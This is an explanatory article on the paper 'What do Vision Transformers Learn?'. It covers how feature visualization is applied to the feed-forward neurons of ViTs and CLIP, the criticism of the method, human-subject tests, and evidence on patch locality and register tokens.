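# "What do Vision Transformers Learn?": visualizing the neurons of vision transformers and CLIP

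## The paper's question and the background to it

*What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, by Amin Ghiasi, Hamid Kazemi and six colleagues at the University of Maryland and New York University, examines what single neurons respond to in vision transformers (ViTs), image models that cut a picture into square patches and process the patches as a sequence. The paper appeared in December 2022, when ViTs were displacing convolutional networks (CNNs), the older kind of image model. Researchers had years of pictures showing what the units inside a CNN respond to, but very few for ViTs. The paper makes four main claims. First, feature visualization, which synthesizes an image to activate a chosen neuron, works on a ViT's feed-forward layers but fails on the queries, keys and values of attention. Second, the tokens that represent patches keep local information until the last layer, which mixes them much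 as averaging would. Third, ViTs make better use of an image's background than CNNs do and depend less on fine texture, though in both kinds of network the neurons progress from edges and textures to whole objects. Fourth, ViTs trained on images with captions, as in the model CLIP, contain neurons for concepts such as death and music.

The work also appears as chapter 7 of Ghiasi's 2022 doctoral thesis at Maryland, *Robustness and Understandability of Deep Models*, and as a chapter in a second Maryland dissertation under the same adviser, *Interpretability of Deep Models Across different Architectures and Modalities*.

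### One picture through a vision transformer

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google introduced the vision transformer (ViT) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They took the transformer, a network design from language processing, and changed it as little as they could to work on images. Their base model with 16-pixel patches, ViT-B/16, is a convenient example because Ghiasi and colleagues ran several of their experiments on it.

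The model cuts a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch is 16 by 16 pixels with three colour channels, which makes a list of 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns this list into a new vector, which in this model also has 768 entries. The model then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that differs for each place in the grid, because without it the later layers would treat the patches as an unordered set. The resulting vector is called a patch token. The sequence also includes a CLS token, which starts from a learned vector and does not correspond to any patch. The classifier uses this token's output from the last layer to make its prediction. Each of the network's 12 blocks therefore takes in 197 vectors and outputs 197 vectors of the same length.

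Each block has two parts, attention and a feed-forward layer. Attention is the only step in which tokens exchange information. The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of one token's query with the keys of all 197 tokens, scales the results and applies a softmax to turn them into positive weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of all 197 values for that token. A token can therefore receive information from a patch on the far side of the picture in a single step if its query matches that patch's key. ViT-B/16 runs twelve of these operations, called heads, in parallel in every block, with queries, keys and values of 64 entries each. It joins the twelve results, applies another linear map and adds the result to the token's existing vector.

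The feed-forward layer processes each token separately. It widens the token's vector from 768 entries to 3,072, applies a nonlinearity, narrows the result back to 768 and again adds it to the token. The 3,072 entries after the nonlinearity are the neurons that the 2022 paper visualizes. Each block has its own set, so the whole model has 36,864. Because the layer applies the same weights to each token, one neuron has 197 activation values for one picture. The 196 values for patches form a 14 × 14 grid, which is the neuron's activation map.

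Such a map is informative only if the token for a given patch still carries information about that patch. The architecture of a CNN ensures this, because early units compute from small neighbourhoods of the image and the neighbourhoods widen gradually with depth. A ViT has no such guarantee. As Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out, only its feed-forward layers are local, while attention is global, and the position embeddings begin training with no information about the two-dimensional layout. In a trained model, they found that some heads in the lowest layers already attended across most of the image, while others attended only over short distances. A ViT could therefore use its patch tokens as general storage for information about the whole image, and a good part of the 2022 paper tests whether it does.

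The missing guarantee also puts ViTs at a disadvantage when they have less training data. Trained only on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, ViTs without strong regularization scored a few percentage points below CNNs of similar size. With 14 million to 300 million training images, ViTs matched or beat CNNs, and in a controlled comparison they needed only a quarter to a half of the compute to reach the same performance.

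### Learning from captions

An ordinary image classifier learns to choose among a fixed list of labels. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) instead trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder (a CNN or a ViT) and a text encoder, which map images and texts to vectors in the same space. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the matching pairs and lowers that of every other pairing in the batch. It does this with a cross-entropy loss for picking the right text for each image and the right image for each text.

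This difference affects what one might expect to find inside the model. Training on labels such as "wolf" rewards a model for telling wolves from 999 other categories. A caption may mention a viewpoint, a mood, a number of objects or an occasion, and an image encoder that represents those will match captions better. Radford and colleagues first tried to predict the exact words of each caption but found this too slow. They switched to a matching task, in which the model only has to identify which whole text belongs to which image. This was four times as efficient as predicting even an unordered bag of the caption's words. The finished model was as accurate on ImageNet as the original ResNet-50, a standard CNN, without using any of ImageNet's training examples.

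### Synthesizing images for neurons

Feature visualization is older than both models. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wanted to know what a unit several layers up in a network computes. One could look for the real images that activate the unit most, but they saw difficulties with that: how many images to keep, how to work out what they have in common, and which part of each image is responsible. They proposed to treat the question as an optimization problem. Hold the network's weights θ fixed, write *h*(θ, *x*) for the activation of the chosen unit on input *x*, and look for

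*x*\* = arg max *h*(θ, *x*), subject to ‖*x*‖ = ρ,

where the constraint fixes the overall magnitude of the image, since otherwise one could raise the activation just by turning up the contrast. The procedure starts from random pixels, computes the gradient of the activation with respect to every pixel, takes a small step in that direction, rescales the image and repeats until the activation stops rising. They called it activation maximization.

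Their networks were small deep belief nets and stacked denoising autoencoders, with no convolutional layers. The images were handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and natural image patches of 12 by 12. The method worked surprisingly well on these, as nine random starting points for the same unit mostly led to roughly the same pattern.

The method worked much worse on large CNNs. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) report that optimizing without restrictions fills the image with noise and high-frequency patterns that excite the neuron strongly but mean nothing to a person. They connect these patterns with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network err, and attribute them partly to CNN layers that skip over pixels and so leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Most of the work between 2009 and 2017 consisted of finding restrictions,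 or regularizers, that keep the optimization from producing such images. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several because earlier pictures had been hard to recognize.

Some regularizers penalize high frequencies directly. Total variation, for example, penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses noise but also real edges. Other regularizers randomly shift, rotate or rescale the image before each step, so that only patterns that survive small changes can build up. The strongest regularizers use a second network that has learned what photographs look like. They produce the most realistic images, but also the hardest to interpret, because a detail could come from either the neuron or the second network. Every feature visualization involves a similar trade-off between readability and certainty about the neuron, so a readable image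 partly reflects the regularizer.

Olah and colleagues used these tools to visualize every channel of GoogLeNet, a CNN trained on ImageNet. A channel is one filter applied at all positions, which makes it the closest CNN equivalent of a feed-forward neuron in a ViT. Google Research's short announcement of the article, *Feature Visualization* (2017), gives the sequence people remember from it: early layers detect edges, and later layers detect textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

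Optimized images can help show what a neuron responds to when its natural exemplars, the real images that activate it most, leave this unclear. Suppose a neuron's top photographs all show birds. The neuron may respond to birds, to their feathers, or to the sky behind them, and the photographs cannot settle which because these things appear together. If the optimized image fills with feathers and contains no bird, that is decent evidence for feathers. Olah and colleagues describe the advantage as separating what causes a neuron to fire from what merely correlates with the cause. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, adds the practical advantage that synthesis with a good enough image prior needs no access to the training set, which may be unavailable.

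Exemplars have strengths too, and the two methods work best as checks on each other. Optimization usually returns one extreme image, while a dataset shows the whole range of things that excite a neuron, weakly as well as strongly. Judging by its single optimized image, one GoogLeNet neuron seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah and colleagues optimized several images at once and rewarded them for differing, some had no eyes in them, and the common element turned out to be fur texture. The real images were consistent with this, and one of them showed a spoon of about the right colour and texture.

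### Neurons that mix things

Another GoogLeNet neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues took such cases as a sign that neurons may be the wrong unit of analysis. The leading hypothesis about why they occur is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions in the same vector, so that a single entry responds to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) demonstrated the effect in deliberately tiny networks three months before the ViT paper appeared. Ghiasi and colleagues similarly suggest that their own failures on the 768-entry vectors came from having too many features for the space.

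A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network designed to separate overlapping features. It turns a model's activation vector into a much longer code that is nearly all zeros, then rebuilds the original vector from the few nonzero entries. Each entry of the code stands for one direction in a learned dictionary. If the superposition hypothesis is right, those directions should match single features better than neurons do. Erhan and colleagues mentioned sparsity as early as 2009 as a way to stop an autoencoder with a long code from merely copying its input.

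The 2022 paper uses "feature" to mean a single neuron. In the literature on superposition, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents, whichever entries of its activation vector are involved, so a claim about one kind of feature may not hold for the other.

### Transformers before December 2022

Feature visualization had done poorly on ViTs partly because its tools were developed for CNNs. DeepInversion, a leading method for synthesizing images, guides the optimization by comparing the image's internal statistics with averages that batch normalization layers store during training. ViTs have no batch normalization, so they lack these stored averages. Other regularizers can be used on ViTs, but someone has to set their weights by hand for each network. The other reason was people's choice of which parts of the network to visualize. According to *Interpretability of Deep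 Models Across different Architectures and Modalities*, standard methods produce uninterpretable, adversarial-looking images when applied to a transformer's keys, queries and values.

The Maryland group had removed the first obstacle in January 2022 with *Plug-In Inversion* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022), which shares five of its six authors with the December paper. *Plug-In Inversion* synthesizes images for whole classes by starting from noise and adjusting the image until the classifier labels it, say, "volcano". It replaces hand-tuned regularizers with random alterations of the image. Jitter shifts the image horizontally and vertically. ColorShift, which the paper introduced, rescales and offsets each colour channel by random amounts, making it hard for the optimization to succeed through colour alone. The method averages the loss over several altered versions at once and builds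 the image in seven stages, expanding outward from a small central patch and increasing the resolution. The same settings worked for CNNs, ViTs and a third family of networks that has neither convolution nor attention.

To measure the result, they made one image per class from a ViT with 32-pixel patches and had a range of other classifiers label it. The classifiers ranked the intended class first 77.0 per cent of the time, against 35.2 per cent for images from DeepDream, an older method with conventional regularizers. On ResMLP, from the third family, the new method did no better than DeepDream (49.2 against 51.3 per cent), so the gain was specific to some architectures, including the ViT.

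Class images are easier to check than neuron images because a class has a name, so anyone can judge whether the image of a volcano looks like a volcano. Nobody knows beforehand what the image for an unnamed neuron in block 6 should show. The December paper reused jitter, ColorShift and the averaging for this harder case.

In October 2022, Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues published *Vision Transformer Visualization*, which pictures "neurons" in ViTs using real photographs instead of synthesized images. The method multiplies each patch of a photograph by one of the model's 768 input filters, then carries the products up through the layers in proportion to the attention weights. The result shows how much of the photograph's content could reach a given entry of a given token. One filter responded to elephants and fish, and another to dogs and cats. In higher layers, the tokens for patches of the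 same object clustered together.

However, their neurons are entries of the 768-entry token vector, and the procedure follows attention and leaves out the feed-forward layers, where Ghiasi and colleagues found their readable images. The two papers therefore hardly overlap. But Ghiasi writes in the thesis that direct visualization of ViT features had not previously been explored, which can be true only of synthesized images of inner neurons.

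## How the images are made and how far they can be trusted

Ghiasi and colleagues keep the core of the activation maximization method that Erhan and colleagues proposed in 2009. Their contribution is in what they maximize, how they keep the images readable and which part of the transformer they apply the method to.

### The recipe

A feed-forward neuron in ViT-B/16 has 196 activations for one picture, one per patch, so the method needs a rule for turning them into a single number. Ghiasi and colleagues add them up. If *a*ₚ(*x*) is the neuron's activation at patch *p* of image *x*, the objective is

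*L*(*x*) = Σₚ *a*ₚ(*x*).

In an invented example, each image has only four patches and the neuron responds to pebbles. One candidate image has very good pebbles in one corner and nothing elsewhere, with activations of 4.0, 0.1, 0 and 0, which sum to 4.1. Another has mediocre pebbles everywhere, with activations of 1.5, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.3, which sum to 5.4. The second image has the higher sum, although none of its patches activates the neuron even half as much as the best patch of the first. Maximizing the sum therefore favors images filled with the pattern. Many of the published images do look like wallpaper, but the repetition alone is not evidence that the neuron responds to repetition.

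Maximizing this sum with no restrictions gives noise, as it does for CNNs, so the recipe adds a penalty on total variation (TV) and several random alterations. Writing *t*ₖ for the *k*-th random alteration, the full problem is

*x*\* = arg max Σₖ [*L*(*t*ₖ(*x*)) − λ TV(*t*ₖ(*x*))], with λ = 0.00005.

Ghiasi and colleagues print a plus sign in front of λ, but they must have meant a minus sign. They describe the term as a penalty, and adding it in a maximization would reward roughness.

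The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Make eight copies of the current image. Shift each one by up to 32 pixels horizontally and vertically (jitter). Then apply ColorShift, which multiplies each colour channel by a random factor between about 0.37 and 2.72 and adds a random offset between −1 and 1. Finally, add independent Gaussian noise to every pixel.
3. Run the eight copies through the frozen network and compute the objective for each.
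4. Compute the gradient of the total with respect to the pixels of the original image, and take one step with Adam, a standard optimizer.
5. Repeat for 400 steps, drawing new shifts, colours and noise each time. The step size falls from 0.1 to zero along a cosine curve.

The added noise, which Ghiasi and colleagues confusingly call "Gaussian smoothing", smooths the neuron's activation as a function of the image rather than blurring the image itself. Averaging over noisy copies replaces the activation at one exact image with the average activation over nearby images, which tends to remove narrow adversarial peaks. The standard deviation of the noise is 1 in the main text's formula, but in the appendix on settings it starts at 0.5 and falls steadily to zero, so the last steps work on an almost clean image.

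Synthesizing one image takes at most 90 seconds on a single consumer graphics card. Finding the photographs that most activate the neurons takes under 20 minutes in ImageNet's validation set and under an hour in its training set. Ghiasi and colleagues show each synthesized image next to photographs that strongly activate the same neuron, often with the neuron's activation map.

### Why the feed-forward layer

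"What do Vision Transformers Learn?" first tried its visualization method on the queries, keys and values of attention. High-frequency patterns dominated the results, and images from early layers looked much like images from deep ones. The 768-entry vectors that enter the attention layers gave roughly meaningful images in the early blocks but not in the deeper ones. The 3,072 feed-forward entries gave much more readable images in all 12 blocks.

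"What do Vision Transformers Learn?" suggests that the ViT has more features than 768 entries can keep separate, so an image that maximizes one entry mixes several features. This crowding would get worse with depth as the number of features grows, and the wider feed-forward layer would give features room to separate. The paper does not test this hypothesis, for example by varying the width of the layer while holding everything else fixed.

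Another difference between the layers could produce the same result. Attention uses queries and keys only through their dot products. Applying the same rotation to all of a head's queries and keys would mix their entries differently but leave every dot product, and so the model's behaviour, unchanged. Little in training therefore pushes a feature to line up with any one entry of a key. The feed-forward nonlinearity acts on each entry separately, which makes single entries special. The 2022 comparison changed the width and the nonlinearity together, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

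Later evidence on the narrow vectors is consistent with the 2022 result on depth. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) visualized single entries of ViT-B/16's 768-entry token vectors in layers 1 to 5. They optimized each image's frequency components instead of its pixels for 1,000 steps, with random shifts, rescaling and rotation. Layers 1 and 2 gave dots, lines and stripes, and by layer 5 the patterns were complex and spread across the whole image. They showed no entries from deeper layers, where visualization failed in 2022. For the output units, one per class, they found the ViT's images more abstract and diffuse than those of three CNNs, without clear boundaries. They judged all of these images by eye and gave no scores.

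The 2022 paper's own evidence for generality is of the same kind. Ghiasi and colleagues applied the recipe to 38 models: two original ViTs, six DeiT models, five CoaT, three ConViT, six PiT, ten Swin and six Twins. These families arrange attention quite differently, and some build in the locality of CNNs. The galleries of images in the appendix are decent evidence that the recipe runs on many architectures without retuning. The appendix has no measure of how readable the images are and no count of the neurons whose images were unreadable.

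### The objection to the noise

The sharpest criticism of the method came in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), where Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel compared how well people understand units in different networks. They followed Ghiasi and colleagues in studying only the feed-forward layers of ViTs, and found that existing CNN methods gave incoherent images there. The 2022 method seemed to give intelligible ones, but they declined to use it because they thought adding large-scale noise amounts to a random search through image space for something that activates the neuron. When they removed or reduced the noise, the images became unintelligible again.

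"Random search" seems too strong a term for the published procedure. The noise alters only the copies that enter the network, and every change to the stored image follows a gradient, whereas a random search would try changes blindly and keep the ones that helped. The finding about removing the noise is more damaging, because it means that the readability of the images depends on one setting, which the 2022 paper supports only with the remark that it "facilitates better visualization". Heavy noise probably also favours coarse, high-contrast patterns because it obscures fine ones, so a neuron that responds to a delicate texture could get a misleadingly bold picture. Zimmermann and colleagues give no figures for their trial without the noise, and Ghiasi and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

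### Tests with people

Because of this objection, Zimmermann and colleagues tested ViTs only with natural exemplars. Their study covered nine models and 767 units. In each trial, an online worker saw two ImageNet photographs, one that activated a unit strongly and one that activated it weakly, and had to identify which was which. To help with the choice, the worker also saw nine reference images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. These references were either photographs or synthesized images. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time. The study collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

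With photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every model. Models with more parameters or more training data did not score higher. The ViTs scored below GoogLeNet, a CNN almost a decade old, although most differences between models were not statistically significant. Synthesized images helped people less than photographs did for all seven models that were not ViTs.

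The 80 per cent figure overstates how well people understand the units, because the two photographs in each trial came from the extreme ends of the unit's activation range. For ResNet-50 and a CLIP-trained ResNet-50, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with photographs at the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs and fell close to chance when they were synthesized. So people who have seen the images that activate a unit most can recognize others like them, but know much less about how the unit ordinarily behaves. The 2022 paper relies on these most activating images, both synthesized and natural.

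In the two CLIP-trained models, one of them a ViT, later layers were clearly easier to understand than early ones, which is more encouraging for the claims about CLIP. In most of the models, a unit's depth hardly predicted how well people understood it. Early layers may be harder to understand partly because people were shown whole photographs. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which studies dictionary features from sparse autoencoders, instead shows the patches that activate a feature most, because an early feature often fires on only a few patches of an image.

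*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports the best human-subject test of synthesized ViT images. Fel and colleagues noticed that standard methods, applied to a ViT, put far more energy into high frequencies than real photographs have. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). The paper's method, MACO, rules out excess high-frequency energy by fixing every magnitude at its average over ImageNet. It optimizes only the phases, which matter most when people recognize objects. It needs no total-variation penalty and only two random alterations, cropping and a little noise.

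The MACO paper tested class images made from a ViT on six other classifiers. The classifiers named the intended class for 48 to 84 per cent of MACO's images and 25 to 62 per cent of those made with the standard Fourier method. In a second test, 174 participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and judged which one the network would favour. Seeing MACO's images roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer compared with seeing no visualizations, while the standard method's images gave no significant improvement. Of the three networks in the study, the ViT was the hardest to interpret.

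This study covers only output units, such as "peacock" or "broccoli", whose meaning is known in advance. It does not settle whether people can interpret the image of an unnamed neuron in block 6. Fel and colleagues cite the 2022 recipe but did not compare MACO with it. MACO also adds noise, of at most 0.1 in either direction, so their results bear on the dispute about noise. In a test on FlexiViT, a ViT that accepts several patch sizes, they removed MACO's cropping and then its noise. Removing the cropping moved the images much further from real photographs than removing the noise did. Noise apparently matters less when something else limits the high frequencies.

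### What a maximum can reveal

A readable image might still be a poor guide to what the network does with photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) devised a check for this and ran it on Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet). They used output units, each of which should respond to photographs of a known class. If the synthesized image for "cat" captures what the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

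Geirhos and colleagues compared the synthesized images with photographs at each layer, using a rank correlation between activations. They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthesized images scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, which means an image made for "cat" was about as unlike photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza was. The similarity rose only in the last third. Differences in the earliest layers might be harmless, since a drawing of a cat also has different edges from a photograph, but the mismatch continued into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues did not test a ViT, so their result is a strong reason to suspect the 2022 images but doesn't show that they fail the same check.

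Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what feature visualization can reveal about a neuron. Suppose the neuron is a function *f* from images to activations, and feature visualization perfectly returns the images with the highest and lowest activation, together with both values. Guessing the midpoint between the two values for a new image *x* gives an error of at most half the range. No method of predicting *f*(*x*) from the visualization can guarantee a smaller error. For any neural network function *f* and any such method, there is another network function with exactly the same visualization for which the prediction is off by at least half the range on some image. No method can even guarantee to tell whether *f*(*x*) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

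Two neurons can both respond most strongly to the same picture of gravel, even if one responds to anything stony and the other only to inputs almost identical to that picture. We can't tell them apart by their maxima. The same result holds for convex and monotonic functions, and guarantees are possible only under very strong assumptions, such as that the function is constant.

This worst-case theorem rules out a guarantee but leaves open how often neurons in trained networks behave like the awkward neuron in the example. It also applies to someone who has only the extreme images, whereas Ghiasi and colleagues add photographs and activation maps. In practice, the theorem supports Geirhos and colleagues' advice to use feature visualization to come up with hypotheses and something else to confirm them. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), which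 synthesizes images from a ViT-based model of tissue samples, contains a similar warning that such images depend on the optimization settings and do not faithfully reconstruct how the model decides.

### Methods that stop maximizing

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) looks for an image whose activations are distributed like those of real photographs, rather than one that maximizes an activation. For a class unit, the method takes 50 photographs of the class and records their activations in several layers. It sorts the values in each channel, averages the sorted lists over the photographs, and adjusts the synthesized image until its sorted values match these averages. Wallpaper patterns score badly under this objective because they produce many more high activations than a photograph would.

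Their comparison includes Plug-In Inversion, the Maryland group's earlier method. The 2022 recipe reuses that method's random alterations, so this is the closest thing to a direct test of the recipe against its successors. The table gives results for class images from ViT-L/32, a large ViT with 32-pixel patches. A separate CLIP model also labelled the images, to check that they could be recognized by a model other than the one that produced them.

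| Images | ViT-L/32 names the intended class (%) | CLIP names the intended class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Fourier method | 17.0 | 10.3 |
| MACO | 24.9 | 17.5 |
| Plug-In Inversion | 100.0 | 38.5 |
| VITAL | 89.6 | 56.0 |
| Real photographs | – | 65.8 |

Plug-In Inversion did better than MACO on this ViT by a wide margin, although MACO is newer. VITAL scored highest when measured with CLIP, which recognized 68.2 per cent of its ViT-L/16 images, compared with 64.8 per cent of real photographs. The 58 participants in a human study also rated VITAL's images above those of the competing methods. Some classes still failed. For example, the ViT-L/32 images for "scorpion" and "water snake" did not clearly show either animal.

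VITAL's images are easier to read because they copy the statistics of real images, but this also makes them less independent of the photographs. They can include things that merely accompany what excites the neuron, a confusion that synthesis was meant to avoid. To reduce this problem for inner neurons, Görgün and colleagues weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target neuron. However, their scores for inner neurons come from ResNet-50, and the ViT results above are all for class units. They leave to future work a way of computing these weights specifically for ViTs.

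Other recent methods rely on image generators. *DEXTER* (2025) optimizes a text prompt until a frozen diffusion model, a network that generates pictures from text, produces an image that activates the chosen neurons. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that a prompt can carry only so much information about a neuron, and they let the activation steer the diffusion model directly. Instead of one extreme image, they draw samples from

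*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) exp(β *s*(*x*)),

where *p* is the distribution of natural images, *s* is the activation and β sets the strength of the pull. With β at zero the samples are ordinary pictures, and as β grows they shift gradually towards images that excite the target. They prove that, of all distributions with a given average activation, this one stays closest to natural images. Their criticism also covers exemplars: a search that keeps every photograph above a threshold returns mostly images that barely pass it, and a small change to the threshold can change the selection. They apply the method to DINOv3, a recent vision model, and their targets are learned dictionary features instead of neurons. A generator brings back the old ambiguity, though, since a convincing detail may come from the diffusion model and not from the feature.

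Researchers still use plain gradient ascent on very large ViTs. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) ran it through V-JEPA 2, a 40-layer video transformer, without an image generator. They optimized images to raise the response that a second model predicts for a given region of the human brain from the transformer's activations. For the region that responds to faces, all five random starts produced eyes, noses or mouths. The best image raised the predicted response to 0.34, about four times the 0.08 for a photograph of a face. A colour version scored almost the same, but Bladon and Bent trusted it less because part of its score came from fine adversarial texture over the face.

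## Where neurons respond and which parts of the image the model uses

One neuron in layer 5 of ViT-B/16 has an optimized image that looks like gravel. The photograph in ImageNet's validation set that activates this neuron most shows a lizard on a pebbly road. In its activation map, nearly all the stony patches light up and the patches with the lizard stay dark. Ghiasi and colleagues show many such maps, which roughly separate the part of a photograph that activates the neuron from the rest.

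This is surprising because a ViT's attention is global. By layer 5, the token for a patch of lizard could easily contain information about the surrounding gravel, and the gravel neuron could fire on the lizard. The neuron doesn't fire there, so the network must have learned to keep information about a patch mostly in that patch's own token.

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues had already found a likely mechanism in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021). Each block adds its output to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it, and most of the signal in a ViT passes through this "skip connection". They measured how strongly a token depends on each part of the input image. After the addition, the token depends mostly on its own patch, even in late layers, whereas the output of late attention layers before the addition depends much less on that patch. So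 attention collects information from the whole image, but adds it to a vector that still holds largely local information.

### The patch-dropping test

A few chosen maps might not be representative, so Ghiasi and colleagues also tested whole layers. They took the images that activate each neuron most and called a patch active if the neuron's activation there was above 0.5. They blacked out every inactive patch and a share of the active ones, then counted how many patches were still active. If each activation depends on the content of its own patch, blacking out 30 per cent of the active patches should leave about 70 per cent of the activity. In every layer but the last, the number of active patches and the sum of the activations both fell roughly linearly as more active patches were blacked out.

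Using both measures helps distinguish local neurons from neurons that respond to the image as a whole. Suppose a neuron fired equally at all patches, with a strength proportional to the total amount of gravel in the picture. Blacking out gravel would lower the sum in proportion, as it would for a local neuron, but the count would stay constant until the shared value dropped below 0.5, then fall to zero. A straight line in both measures is decent evidence against this kind of neuron. However, the test uses only the images that activate each neuron most, and a curve for a whole layer could hide a minority of neurons that behave differently.

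### The last layer

Activation maps look different in layer 12. For example, the map for a neuron that responds to shopping carts is fairly even across the whole photograph. Ghiasi and colleagues ran two experiments on ViT-B/16 to find out what this layer does.

One experiment kept the CLS token away from the patches until layer 12, the last layer. In layers 1 to 11, the patches attended only to one another. The experimenters then inserted a CLS vector computed by running the network without an image, so it was the same for every photograph. The token therefore had only the last layer in which to collect everything the classifier needed.

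The other experiment left the network intact. It applied the classifier trained on the CLS token to each patch's final token in turn, with no further training.

| What the classifier reads | Top-1 accuracy (%) | Top-5 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLS token, normal network | 84.20 | 97.16 |
| CLS token, kept out until layer 12 | 78.61 | 94.18 |
| One patch token, average over positions | 75.75 | 90.99 |
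| One patch token, best position | 80.16 | 95.65 |

"What do Vision Transformers Learn?" concludes that the CLS token plays a minor role before layer 12, and that this layer works as a learned global pooling operation, similar to the averaging step at the end of many CNNs. According to the paper, the layer treats the CLS token like any other token, so it makes every token global to make the CLS token global. Making them all global isn't strictly necessary, since attention weights depend on each token's query and a CLS query could gather information differently from a patch query.

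Strikingly, a classifier can get three quarters of the images right from a kind of token it was never trained on. Ghiasi and colleagues also infer that all tokens end up with "roughly identical information", but that is a much stronger claim. The accuracy depends only on the information in a token that identifies the class. Two tokens can both indicate a shopping cart and still differ in everything else, including which patches they came from.

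Raghu and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared final tokens with input patches using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same images. Even in the final block, tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to their own patches, while tokens at the edge also resembled other edge patches. Simple classifiers trained on single patch tokens did poorly unless the ViT had learned to classify from the average of all its tokens instead of from a CLS token.

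Part of this conflict may come from the different set-ups. Raghu and colleagues mostly studied models pretrained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of 300 million images, and fitted their single-token classifiers to only ten ImageNet images per class. Ghiasi and colleagues took ViT-B/16 from a public software package. According to PyPI's *ViT PyTorch* page, that model was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and then fine-tuned on the usual 1,000 classes. Its classifier was therefore trained on the full training set, and fine-tuning may have spread information about the class across more tokens.

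Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, tested whether final patch tokens carry information about class and location. In DeiT3-M, a medium-sized ViT trained on labels, a linear classifier using one ordinary patch token classified 69.18 per cent of images correctly, against 81.08 per cent using the CLS token. Another linear model predicted each token's place in the 14 by 14 grid with 7.53 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give about 0.5 per cent. So a ViT can spread class information across its tokens while keeping some trace of their locations, which fits the accuracies from 2022 and a weaker version of the conclusion.

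The CLS token experiment shows that one block is enough to collect the information needed to classify most images, but not that the intact network collects it that late. The 5.6-point loss could mean that the token normally starts collecting information earlier, or that the altered network is processing unfamiliar inputs. In unaltered ViTs, Raghu and colleagues found that the CLS token changed little in the first half of the network and rapidly in the second, mostly through the feed-forward layers. Patch tokens showed the reverse pattern. This supports a minor role for the CLS token in early layers, but suggests that its role grows from around the middle of the network.

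### Patches that the model uses for storage

The 2022 paper describes ViTs as preserving the positions of patches "instead of using them as global information stores". Nine months later, *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that many ViTs do use a few patches to store global information.

Their main example was the largest version of DINOv2, a 40-layer ViT that learns from images without labels. About 2.4 per cent of its patch tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These outliers appeared around layer 15, mostly in patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background. A linear model could recover a token's position 41.7 per cent of the time for ordinary tokens, but only 22.8 per cent of the time for outliers. It also reconstructed a patch's pixels less well from an outlier. Yet outliers were better for classifying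 the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft types, a classifier was right 79.1 per cent of the time using one outlier token and 17.1 per cent using one ordinary token. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet, where the figures were 69.0 and 65.8 per cent.

Darcet and colleagues suggest that the network learns to recognize patches with redundant content and reuses their tokens to store and process global information. To test this, they retrained the models with a few blank tokens, called registers, added to the input. The outliers disappeared, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly.

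It isn't clear which ViTs develop outliers. In DINOv2, Darcet and colleagues saw them only in the three largest sizes and only after a third of training, but models trained on labels or captions already had them at the base size. Baxevanakis and colleagues found them in even smaller models, and OpenCLIP's base model seemed more prone to them than a much larger version. These studies didn't test the ViT-B/16 used in the 2022 experiments, so they don't show that its patches behave this way. If about 2 per cent of its patches did, the lines in the patch-dropping test would still be almost straight.

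The pattern also depends on the architecture. In Swin, a family of ViTs that restricts attention to windows, the tokens with the longest vectors clustered on meaningful parts of the picture. These tokens allowed more accurate pixel reconstruction than ordinary tokens did, the opposite of the result in DINOv2. However, Baxevanakis and colleagues labelled the 2 per cent of tokens with the longest vectors as outliers in every model, including models where those tokens don't form a distinct group.

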